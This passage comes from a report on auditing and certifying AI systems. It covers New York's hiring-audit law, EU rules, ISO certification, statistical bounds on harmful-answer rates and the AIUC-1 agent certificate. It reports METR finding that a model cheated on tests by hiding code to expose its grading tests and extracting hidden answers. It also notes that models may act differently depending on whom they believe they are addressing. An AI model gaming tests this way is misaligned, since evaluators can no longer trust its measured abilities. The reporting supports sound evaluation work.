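Once the auditor has the figure, the employer must publish it and may then keep using the software. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require anyone to fix a tool that scores badly. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the result.

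Other laws still apply. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent. An employer facing such a claim over the 0.67 would need to show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory alternative would work. By contrast, a federal executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority. But the results an employer publishes to comply with the city's law may still be used as evidence in a lawsuit against it.

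### What employers published, and what they kept back

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each, and record anything that looked like a bias audit or a notice to candidates. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. In all, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

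The study cannot show that about 95 per cent of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one that gave it more weight would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, so they can't tell a violation from an exemption, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. That is a real effect of the law, though it is hard to know whether applicants benefited.

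Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. A companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024), who examined public comments on the city's draft rules and interviewed people in the auditing business, offers a possible explanation. According to Wright and colleagues, the interviewees said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

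The interviews also help explain why the audits themselves could be weak. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed, which the software vendor often holds rather than the employer who hired them. They worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors choose favourable data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites the study and notes that people in the field also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

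Interviews cannot establish how often employers hide bad results, and auditors would benefit from a stricter law. But the auditors' account fits the incentives, because Wright and colleagues put the largest possible fine at $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. They also learned of an employer that had taken down its report before their search began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply to their inquiry, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

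Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection, which took them hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference from the earlier finding arises because the earlier study counted individual ratios and this one counted audits. An audit usually contains many ratios, so a small share of low ratios can still affect a large share of audits. The nine low ratios in the earlier study could have come from as few as one or as many as nine of its thirteen distinct reports. For an applicant, the share of audits with a low ratio is probably the more useful number, because a tool that treats most groups alike may still disadvantage the applicant's own.

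Missing data makes either number hard to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Suppose that 60 more people applied in the earlier example without stating their group. If all 60 belonged to the second group and the software rejected every one, that group's selection rate would be 36 out of 240, or 0.15, and its impact ratio would be 0.5. If the software advanced all of them, the rate would be 96 out of 240, or 0.40, and the ratio would be 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind wherever they had the numbers, and 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They admit that this assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent.

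Some of the data had little to do with the employer. The city lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same software, so a company can post an audit containing few or none of its own applicants. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicant scores. Random scores tend to be similar for every group, regardless of how the software scores real applicants.

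Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), observe that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed anyone.

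### Waiting for complaints

The city could have corrected some of this by checking the audits, but it mostly waited for people to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read procedures and called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75 per cent of the test calls, so those calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

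The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. The department disputed that non-compliance was widespread. However, the sample probably understates the problem because it excluded companies that had published nothing. The department had chosen the companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union.

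The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had arranged for technical support from another city office but did not consistently use it when deciding whether a tool fell under the law. The Comptroller also concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the department lacked powers to investigate on its own initiative.

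Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part, citing limited resources. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up ways to find violators without a complaint, which would have addressed the main weakness. Timko and Schmidt, who report this, work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells Local Law 144 audits and stands to gain if employers expect tougher enforcement.

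Enforcement may now become tougher. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department around the time the Comptroller's criticism was circulating. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more money, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. But most of his announced initiatives concern prices and subscriptions, and there is little sign yet of a campaign on hiring audits.

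### Annual audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids two of New York's mistakes. A company cannot easily decide for itself that it is exempt, because the Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the Union. Each of these companies must also pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor has to give a verdict. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the auditor's task as assessing compliance with all of the Act's obligations to "a reasonable level of assurance", the stronger of the two levels that accountants use.

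Under the Act's wording, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for taking them. The platform then has a month to adopt a plan for carrying them out, or to justify doing something else. New York's law has no equivalent step.

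One of the Act's narrower rules requires a large platform to offer at least one version of its feed that does not rely on profiling the user. An auditor who finds that this option exists and works can give a positive opinion on that rule. If the option worked but had a confusing label, the auditor could add a comment recommending a clearer one. If the platform kept using people's viewing history after they switched profiling off, the opinion should be negative. The European Commission can investigate and fine a company for breaking the rule, but the auditor cannot.

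Large accounting firms carried out much of the first round of audits. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also cites EY's reports on Google Search and Pinterest, the latter redacted. These firms know how to trace a control through a company's records, which is useful for checking compliance with many of the Act's procedural duties.

It is less clear whether the same methods suit a recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees. The auditor in the feed example could establish that the company had designed and displayed the option by reading the platform's documents, interviewing an engineer and looking at the settings page. To learn whether the option works, she could open test accounts, give them different viewing habits, turn profiling off and check whether their feeds still differed in ways that matched those habits.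 *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines first-round reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, including how they treat the rules on recommender systems. It favours adding this kind of algorithmic testing to the compliance audit.

The broader duties are even harder to audit. Platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and an auditor has to judge whether they did so properly. *Doing Audits Right?* suggests sampling and legal analysis of content as part of the solution. An auditor could, for example, draw a random sample of posts, have lawyers decide which are illegal, and compare the result with the platform's own estimate. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which discusses a draft of the Commission's detailed audit rules, suggests that such rules could specify how to assess these risks and which factors to consider. Without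 those details, the criteria are too vague, like a promise by Larkmoor of "appropriate evaluation".

### Who assesses a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to undergo a conformity assessment, an older European method in which a product is checked against legal requirements before it goes on sale. The provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

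The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved for the purpose.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification of faces or recognition of emotions | The provider, if it fully applies the official European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
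| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Generally a notified body, under the rules for that product | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026. The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products.

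A provider that assesses its own system has to check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows the AI system meets them too, and that the way it designed and monitors the system matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles. No outsider has to read the documents before the first sale, but public authorities can inspect them later and take action if they are false.

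A notified body reviews the provider's quality system and technical documentation. It can examine the training and testing data, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it can ask for more tests or run its own. If the AI system passes, the body issues a certificate and then audits the quality system periodically.

New York and the EU regulate software that screens job applicants differently. New York requires an outside auditor but sets no standard for the result. The EU sets requirements, including a duty to check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but lets the provider decide whether it has met them. Neither requires an independent party to judge the software against a set level of fairness. The EU does not prescribe an impact ratio either, so a European provider that found the same impact ratio of 0.67 would have to explain in its own documentation why that was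 acceptable.

If a company builds a hiring tool on Larkmoor's chat model, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must do a conformity assessment, relying partly on what Larkmoor tells it about the model. The chat model itself does not need an assessment merely because it is a powerful general-purpose model.

### A certificate for the management system

Companies can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023 for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certificate does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act.

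To certify Larkmoor, an auditor would check that its leaders had approved an AI policy and made named people responsible for it. The auditor would also look for a procedure for assessing risks and a system's effects on people, and for records showing that staff had followed it. Larkmoor would also need to show that it audits itself, that managers review the results, and that someone corrects the faults. The standard lists controls, and Larkmoor must justify leaving any out. After certification, the auditor normally returns every year and does a full reassessment in the third year.

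ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds AI-specific rules, such as what their auditors need to know, to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. This should make it harder for a firm that doesn't understand machine learning to sell certificates, but it doesn't change what the certificate covers.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit how often a model may give harmful answers, so Larkmoor sets its own limit. The tester in the earlier example found that the model gave harmful answers to 1.5 per cent of disguised weapons requests. As long as Larkmoor followed its procedure, it could enter this in its risk register, assign an engineer, set a repair date and keep its certificate while customers went on using the model. A rival with a much safer model could fail certification because it had not recorded who was responsible for the model.

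A business customer can still learn from the certificate that Larkmoor has a process for dealing with faults and that an outsider has seen it operate. The customer should also read its scope, since a company may seek certification for one product or office and leave out the rest.

### The PIP breast implants

European courts have dealt with a case about silicone breast implants whose maker, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had a certified quality system. To sell the implants in the EU, PIP needed a notified body to audit that system, and it appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) describes the case of one patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards,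 and Schmitt had her implants removed. By then PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

PIP made many of its implants under a different quality system from the one it showed the certifier. An auditor can confirm that a factory has a sound procedure for buying approved silicone and still not know what is in the implants if the staff hide the barrels of unapproved silicone before he arrives. Schmitt argued that TÜV Rheinland could have found the fraud by checking delivery notes and invoices, because PIP had not bought enough of the approved material. Larkmoor's auditor used the same technique to compile her list of releases.

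In Case C-219/15, referred by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that the medical devices directive then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine manufacturers' business records. They did have to be alert, and if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations.

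The ruling was less favourable to certifiers on the purpose of their role. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the Court saw this purpose as protecting end users, even though the manufacturer appoints the notified body. The Court left national courts to decide whether patients could therefore claim damages from the certifier. French and German courts had already disagreed. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while every German court to consider the question had found for the firm.

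The German Federal Court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because it found no breach of the certifier's duties on the facts before it. French litigation continued through several appeals, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The two courts disagreed about whether the same certifier's work for the same manufacturer had been good enough, partly because the directive specified so little about what the work should include.

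EU lawmakers have since filled much of that gap for medical devices. Under the regulation that replaced the directive, a notified body must visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The AI Act requires periodic audits of a certified provider's quality system and allows the notified body to run further tests on the AI system during those audits, but it does not require unannounced visits.

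## Certifying how a model behaves by testing it

To find out how often Larkmoor's chat model gives harmful answers, a tester has to run it many times, count the failures, and work out what the count implies about untested uses. A management-system certificate does not show this failure rate. The test results can support a behavioural certificate, but only for a claim that the tester wrote down precisely before starting.

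### Writing the claim down

The claim that a model "does not help people make weapons" is too vague to test, so the tester first has to define the behaviour. They might agree with weapons specialists that an answer is harmful if it contains a usable step that goes beyond a school textbook.

Next he has to define the population of inputs, which is the full set of requests his sample represents. Larkmoor's 0.4 per cent and the tester's 1.5 per cent are both correct, because plain and disguised requests are different populations. A tester can avoid confusion by publishing the procedure that generates the requests. *Lumos* (2025) presents a programming language for this purpose. The tester describes a population of prompts as a graph, and a program draws random, independent prompts from it. In one application, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe responses at least 90 per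 cent of the time when asked about right turns in the rain. That figure applies to the scenes the program generated, which may differ from real roads.

The tester also needs a scorer (a person, a program or another model that decides whether each answer is harmful), a limit on the failure rate, and a confidence level. He can then make a claim that another tester could check. For example, he might claim with 95 per cent confidence that version 4 of Larkmoor's model, with its usual filters and settings, gives a harmful answer to at most one in 1,000 requests from a named collection, as judged by named specialists under published rules.

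### What a clean run proves

Suppose the tester sends n requests and sees no failures. Let p be the model's true failure rate. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. For 95 per cent confidence, he finds the p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

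(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests cannot show that. To support a limit of one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs ln(0.05) divided by ln(0.9999), or 29,956 tests without a failure. If a specialist takes five minutes to grade each answer, that is about 2,500 hours of work. A limit of one in a million would take a hundred times as long.

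The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, not how likely the model is to meet the limit. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, about one tester in twenty would still get a clean run and wrongly report that the rate was below it. Larkmoor could exploit this by repeating the test until a batch came back clean. With a true rate of 0.1 per cent, each batch of 3,000 requests has about a 5 per cent chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean batch in twenty is about 64 per cent. The tester should fix the number of tests in advance and report every batch.

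Testers can also choose between versions of the formula. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5 per cent between an upper and a lower bound. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, or 0.12 per cent for 3,000 clean tests. Testers should name the version they used in the certificate.

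The tester can still issue a certificate if the model fails a few times, but he needs more tests. If he allows for one failure, he needs about 47,400 tests to support the limit of one in 10,000. His result for Larkmoor, 30 failures in 2,000 tests, gives a two-sided interval of roughly 1.0 to 2.1 per cent for the failure rate.

### Where chatbots and agents break the assumptions

The formula is exact for drawing coloured balls from a bag, but each of its assumptions can fail for chatbots and agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools).

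Tests are often not independent. A tester might write 100 basic requests and produce 30 rewordings of each. If the model always passes or fails all 30 together, the 3,000 tests amount to only 100 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent. The steps in an agent's task are not independent either, because an early mistake can affect every later step, so the tester should count the whole task as one test.

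Nobody knows the full population of inputs either. Larkmoor can sample last month's conversations, but next month's customers may use the model for something new. An agent's inputs also include emails, the output of other programs, and web pages written by strangers. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, points out that agents choose their tools while running and that the text they process can influence them.

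That stranger may be an attacker looking for the worst case, which random testing can miss because it measures the average failure rate. Suppose one phrasing in a million always defeats Larkmoor's safeguards. A tester who draws 3,000 random phrasings has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and post it online. Even without such a phrasing, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

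The formula also depends on the scorer grading every answer correctly. If the scorer catches only 60 of every 100 harmful answers, finding none in 3,000 answers puts an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the rate of failures it would catch, and about 0.17 per cent on the rate of all failures. To make this correction, the tester needs to know what share of harmful answers the scorer misses, which requires a separate test of the scorer on answers that experts have already graded.

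Finally, the model must behave in use as it did in the test. It might not, because Larkmoor might update it or because it might behave differently with testers. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce found small differences depending on whom a model believed it was addressing.

### When the scorer decides the result

A scorer can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. In some experiments, Nazeri and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it contains any of three chemical names. This rule is convenient for demonstrating a mathematical method, but it would count a refusal that mentioned one of the chemicals as harmful and would pass instructions that used a trade name instead.

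The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability or behaviour that matters. Its example is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A high score might show real skill at attacking computers, or only skill at puzzles. A test can also be so easy that every model passes, or so hard that models fail it even though they can already do something dangerous. People who repeat a developer's tests sometimes find that the results change with small differences in wording or in the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

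In June 2026 METR showed how much one scoring rule can affect a model's score. It measured the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not a measure of how long the model can run. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

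The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

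| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The interval in the second row is so wide because METR, after discarding the attempts, had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have passed comfortably under the usual rule and failed under either of the others.

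How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on what the test is meant to show. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because the model did not do the job. When the test is meant to show that a model's dangerous abilities are below some limit, the usual rule of counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, and finding a way around the rules is itself a worrying skill. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

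METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement that the test does not certify.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The 3/n formula uses only whether each answer passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same requests by estimating each one's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to that exact request. A model that refuses a request in one test might still comply once in 10,000 tries, so two requests can both pass even though one is a hundred times more likely to produce a harmful answer.

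The researchers look at the most dangerous requests in the sample and measure how quickly the danger grows with sample size. Suppose that in Larkmoor's evaluation the worst request in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in a typical thousand has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in sample size, the worst of 10,000 requests would succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

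In the paper's notation, only one request in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n), and −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. The researchers fit this law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation and extrapolate from it. They chose it because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the risk of events such as hundred-year floods, predicts this pattern for a wide class of distributions.

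They tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across their tests of worst-case forecasts, it was that close 72 per cent of the time. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. A forecast that was too low would falsely reassure Larkmoor.

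Small risks can also add up across many requests. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63 per cent.

This forecast is not guaranteed to hold. It assumes that future requests come from the same population as those in the evaluation, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. They checked forecasts for samples up to a thousand times larger than the evaluation, but a popular chatbot may handle billions of requests. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because testing for every useful answer takes much more computation.

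Estimating a tiny probability of failure for a single request is hard because a tester might need millions of attempts to see one failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of attempts by steering the model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. If the steered model gives a particular harmful answer 100,000 times as often as the original model, each appearance counts as one hundred-thousandth of a failure. The method of Jones and colleagues requires this kind of estimate for each request, so a tester could combine the two methods.

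### From noisy pictures to language models

Mathematical certificates for neural networks began with simpler systems. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues published an influential result on randomised smoothing, a technique for image classifiers. The user adds random noise to many copies of a picture, asks the classifier to label each copy, and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the original picture below a certain size can alter the result. For example, an attacker who changes the pixels of a stop sign by less than that amount cannot get it labelled as a speed limit sign.

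The guarantee covers every small change to one picture, including changes nobody has thought of. But it applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier, and it comes with a confidence level because the user estimates the vote from a sample. It is also difficult to extend to language, because an attacker can rewrite a whole request, and changing one word can reverse a request's meaning.

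In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) obtain a guarantee for every possible prompt by adding a second model. For a medical chatbot, they train a small guide model only on medical text. The main model generates an answer, and the guide calculates how likely it would be to write the same answer without the prompt. If the main model was too many times more likely than the guide to write that answer, the system discards it and tries again. After T attempts, the system declines to reply.

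For an answer y with N tokens (the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time), the probability that the system gives that answer is at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

where G(y) is the guide's probability and k sets how strict the check is. The system can return y only if the main model's probability is no more than 2^(kN) × G(y), and it has T chances to do so. The user's prompt doesn't appear in the formula, so no wording can raise the bound. For example, if the guide gives a ten-token sentence about tax fraud a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and k is 5 with one attempt, the bound is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

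The protection also blocks legitimate answers. In the medical experiment, a bound of one in 100,000 on the probability of each off-topic answer in a test collection required the system to reject 15 per cent of legitimate answers. The share of questions in a standard medical set that the system could answer correctly fell from 73.4 to 66.7 per cent. With a bound of one in ten billion, that share fell to 47.7 per cent.

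The larger weakness is that the bound applies to each exact answer separately. If the same dangerous instructions can be worded in 100,000 ways, and each wording has a probability of at most one in 100,000, the model could still be certain to give one of them. The check also ignores context. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot's answer "Once a year" counts as safe even when the question is how often to shower.

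### Searching the tree of possible answers

Other researchers start from a single prompt and try to account for all the answers a model could give. They treat these answers as a tree that branches at each token, with a probability on every branch. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) searches the most likely branches first and uses a scorer to mark each finished answer as acceptable or not. If acceptable answers so far account for 90 per cent of the probability and unacceptable ones for 2 per cent, the other 8 per cent is unresolved, so the total probability of an acceptable answer is between 90 and 98 per cent. If the scorer is right, this range has no margin of error, unlike an estimate from random samples. The range narrows as the search continues.

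The researchers tested five open-weight models for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget, their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did. They also drew random prompts from a population of requests wrapped in adversarial instructions, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of that population was risky for each model and task. To use the method, a tester needs the model's exact token probabilities, which a developer may not provide.

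Nazeri and colleagues search a similar tree for harmful answers only. They add up the probabilities of the harmful branches they find, which gives a lower bound on the rate of harmful answers, since the search may miss some branches. When a small Llama model was asked about robbing a bank, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 10 per cent. The tree search, with the same budget, proved that the rate was at least one in about 750,000. The true rate could be almost anywhere between those numbers. Wadhwa and colleagues object that a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. It can still refute a developer's claim that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, and the developer can use the examples the search finds to repair the model.

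### Certifying the scorer

Specialists cannot grade millions of answers, so testers increasingly use a language model, called a judge, to score them. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) offer a certificate for such judges in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They adjust an existing safety model using examples that people have labelled, and compress the adjustment into as few bits as possible. A very short adjustment cannot memorise thousands of examples, so a judge that does well on them has probably learned something that also applies to new examples.

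In one case the researchers compressed the adjustment from 576 bits to 80. If a judge made no mistakes on 10,000 labelled examples, this would lower their formula's upper limit on its true error rate from about 4.1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. A simple test with the same result on 10,000 fresh examples would give a tighter limit of 0.03 per cent, but the tester would have to keep those examples out of training, and good labelled examples are scarce.

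The certificate covers answers from one fixed system to one fixed population of prompts, so it must be recalculated if Larkmoor changes its model's instructions. It also gives an upper limit on the judge's average error, which can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that approves everything is wrong only 0.01 per cent of the time. The tester of Larkmoor's model needs to know how many harmful answers the judge misses, which an average error rate doesn't show.

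These methods are easiest to compare side by side. "With confidence" means the result depends on random samples and can occasionally be wrong.

| Method | Prompts covered | Answers covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run of n tests | A stated population, on average | Any answer the scorer would mark as harmful | Upper limit on the failure rate, with confidence |
| Rare-failure forecast | The next n requests from the same population | Answers showing a chosen behaviour | Estimate of the worst or total risk, without a guarantee |
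| Randomised smoothing | Every small change to one picture | The majority label | The label stays the same, with confidence |
| Guide model | Every possible prompt | Each exact answer on a finite list | Upper limit on the probability of that answer |
| Full tree search | One prompt, or a sample from a stated population | All answers to each prompt | Upper and lower limits for one prompt; for a population, the share of risky prompts, with confidence |
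| Search for harmful branches | One prompt | Harmful answers found so far | Lower limit on the probability of harm |
| Compressed judge | A fixed population | Answers from one fixed system | Upper limit on the judge's average error, with confidence |

None of them gives Larkmoor what it would most like to advertise, a low limit on all harmful answers to all possible prompts.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for sale

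Companies that buy AI agents want some assurance now, and a commercial market has formed to provide it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC would offer standards, audits and liability insurance together, and that it compared its plans with the crash tests that car insurers helped to establish.

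AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An accredited auditor collects evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. AINews reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

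Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says an assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. The first step is to choose which agents to assess. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards. According to a copy of the same description published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC then helps the company close those gaps. The company therefore gets some technical assistance while working toward the certificate.

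The audit is annual, with new technical tests every quarter. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements for companies to have outsiders test at least every three months for harmful answers and, separately, for answers outside the agent's intended scope. The requirements as listed there do not set a maximum failure rate.

If an agent passed 5,000 simulated attacks without a failure, and the attacks were independent samples from one population, its failure rate would be below about 0.06 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the attacks cover several kinds of risk. If AIUC divided them equally among four kinds, each would get 1,250 tests, and the limit for each would rise to about 0.24 per cent. Even that figure is probably too optimistic, because attack prompts are often variations on a few known tricks. The tests are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often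 customers will encounter them.

The certificate can also help a company get insurance. LRQA, an assurance firm that offers services related to AIUC-1, reports that ElevenLabs used its certificate to get an insurance policy for its voice agents. AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives their company a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if certified agents caused harm.

The most useful outside assessment is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser. He considers the certificate useful evidence that someone has tested controls specific to agents, and advises buyers to check which agent, model version, tools and data the audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to submit. A company can meet some requirements in the safety and society areas with documents alone. Buyers should also ask for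 the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Zeltser also notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. For other certificates, several organisations usually split these jobs.

There is some evidence that the industry accepts AIUC-1. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, though according to Sensiba the Alliance also helped develop the standard. No independent study appears to have tested whether certified agents leak less data or give fewer harmful answers than similar uncertified ones. Insurance claims could eventually allow this comparison, if insurers cover enough agents of both kinds and publish the results.

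## How access limits what an auditor can find

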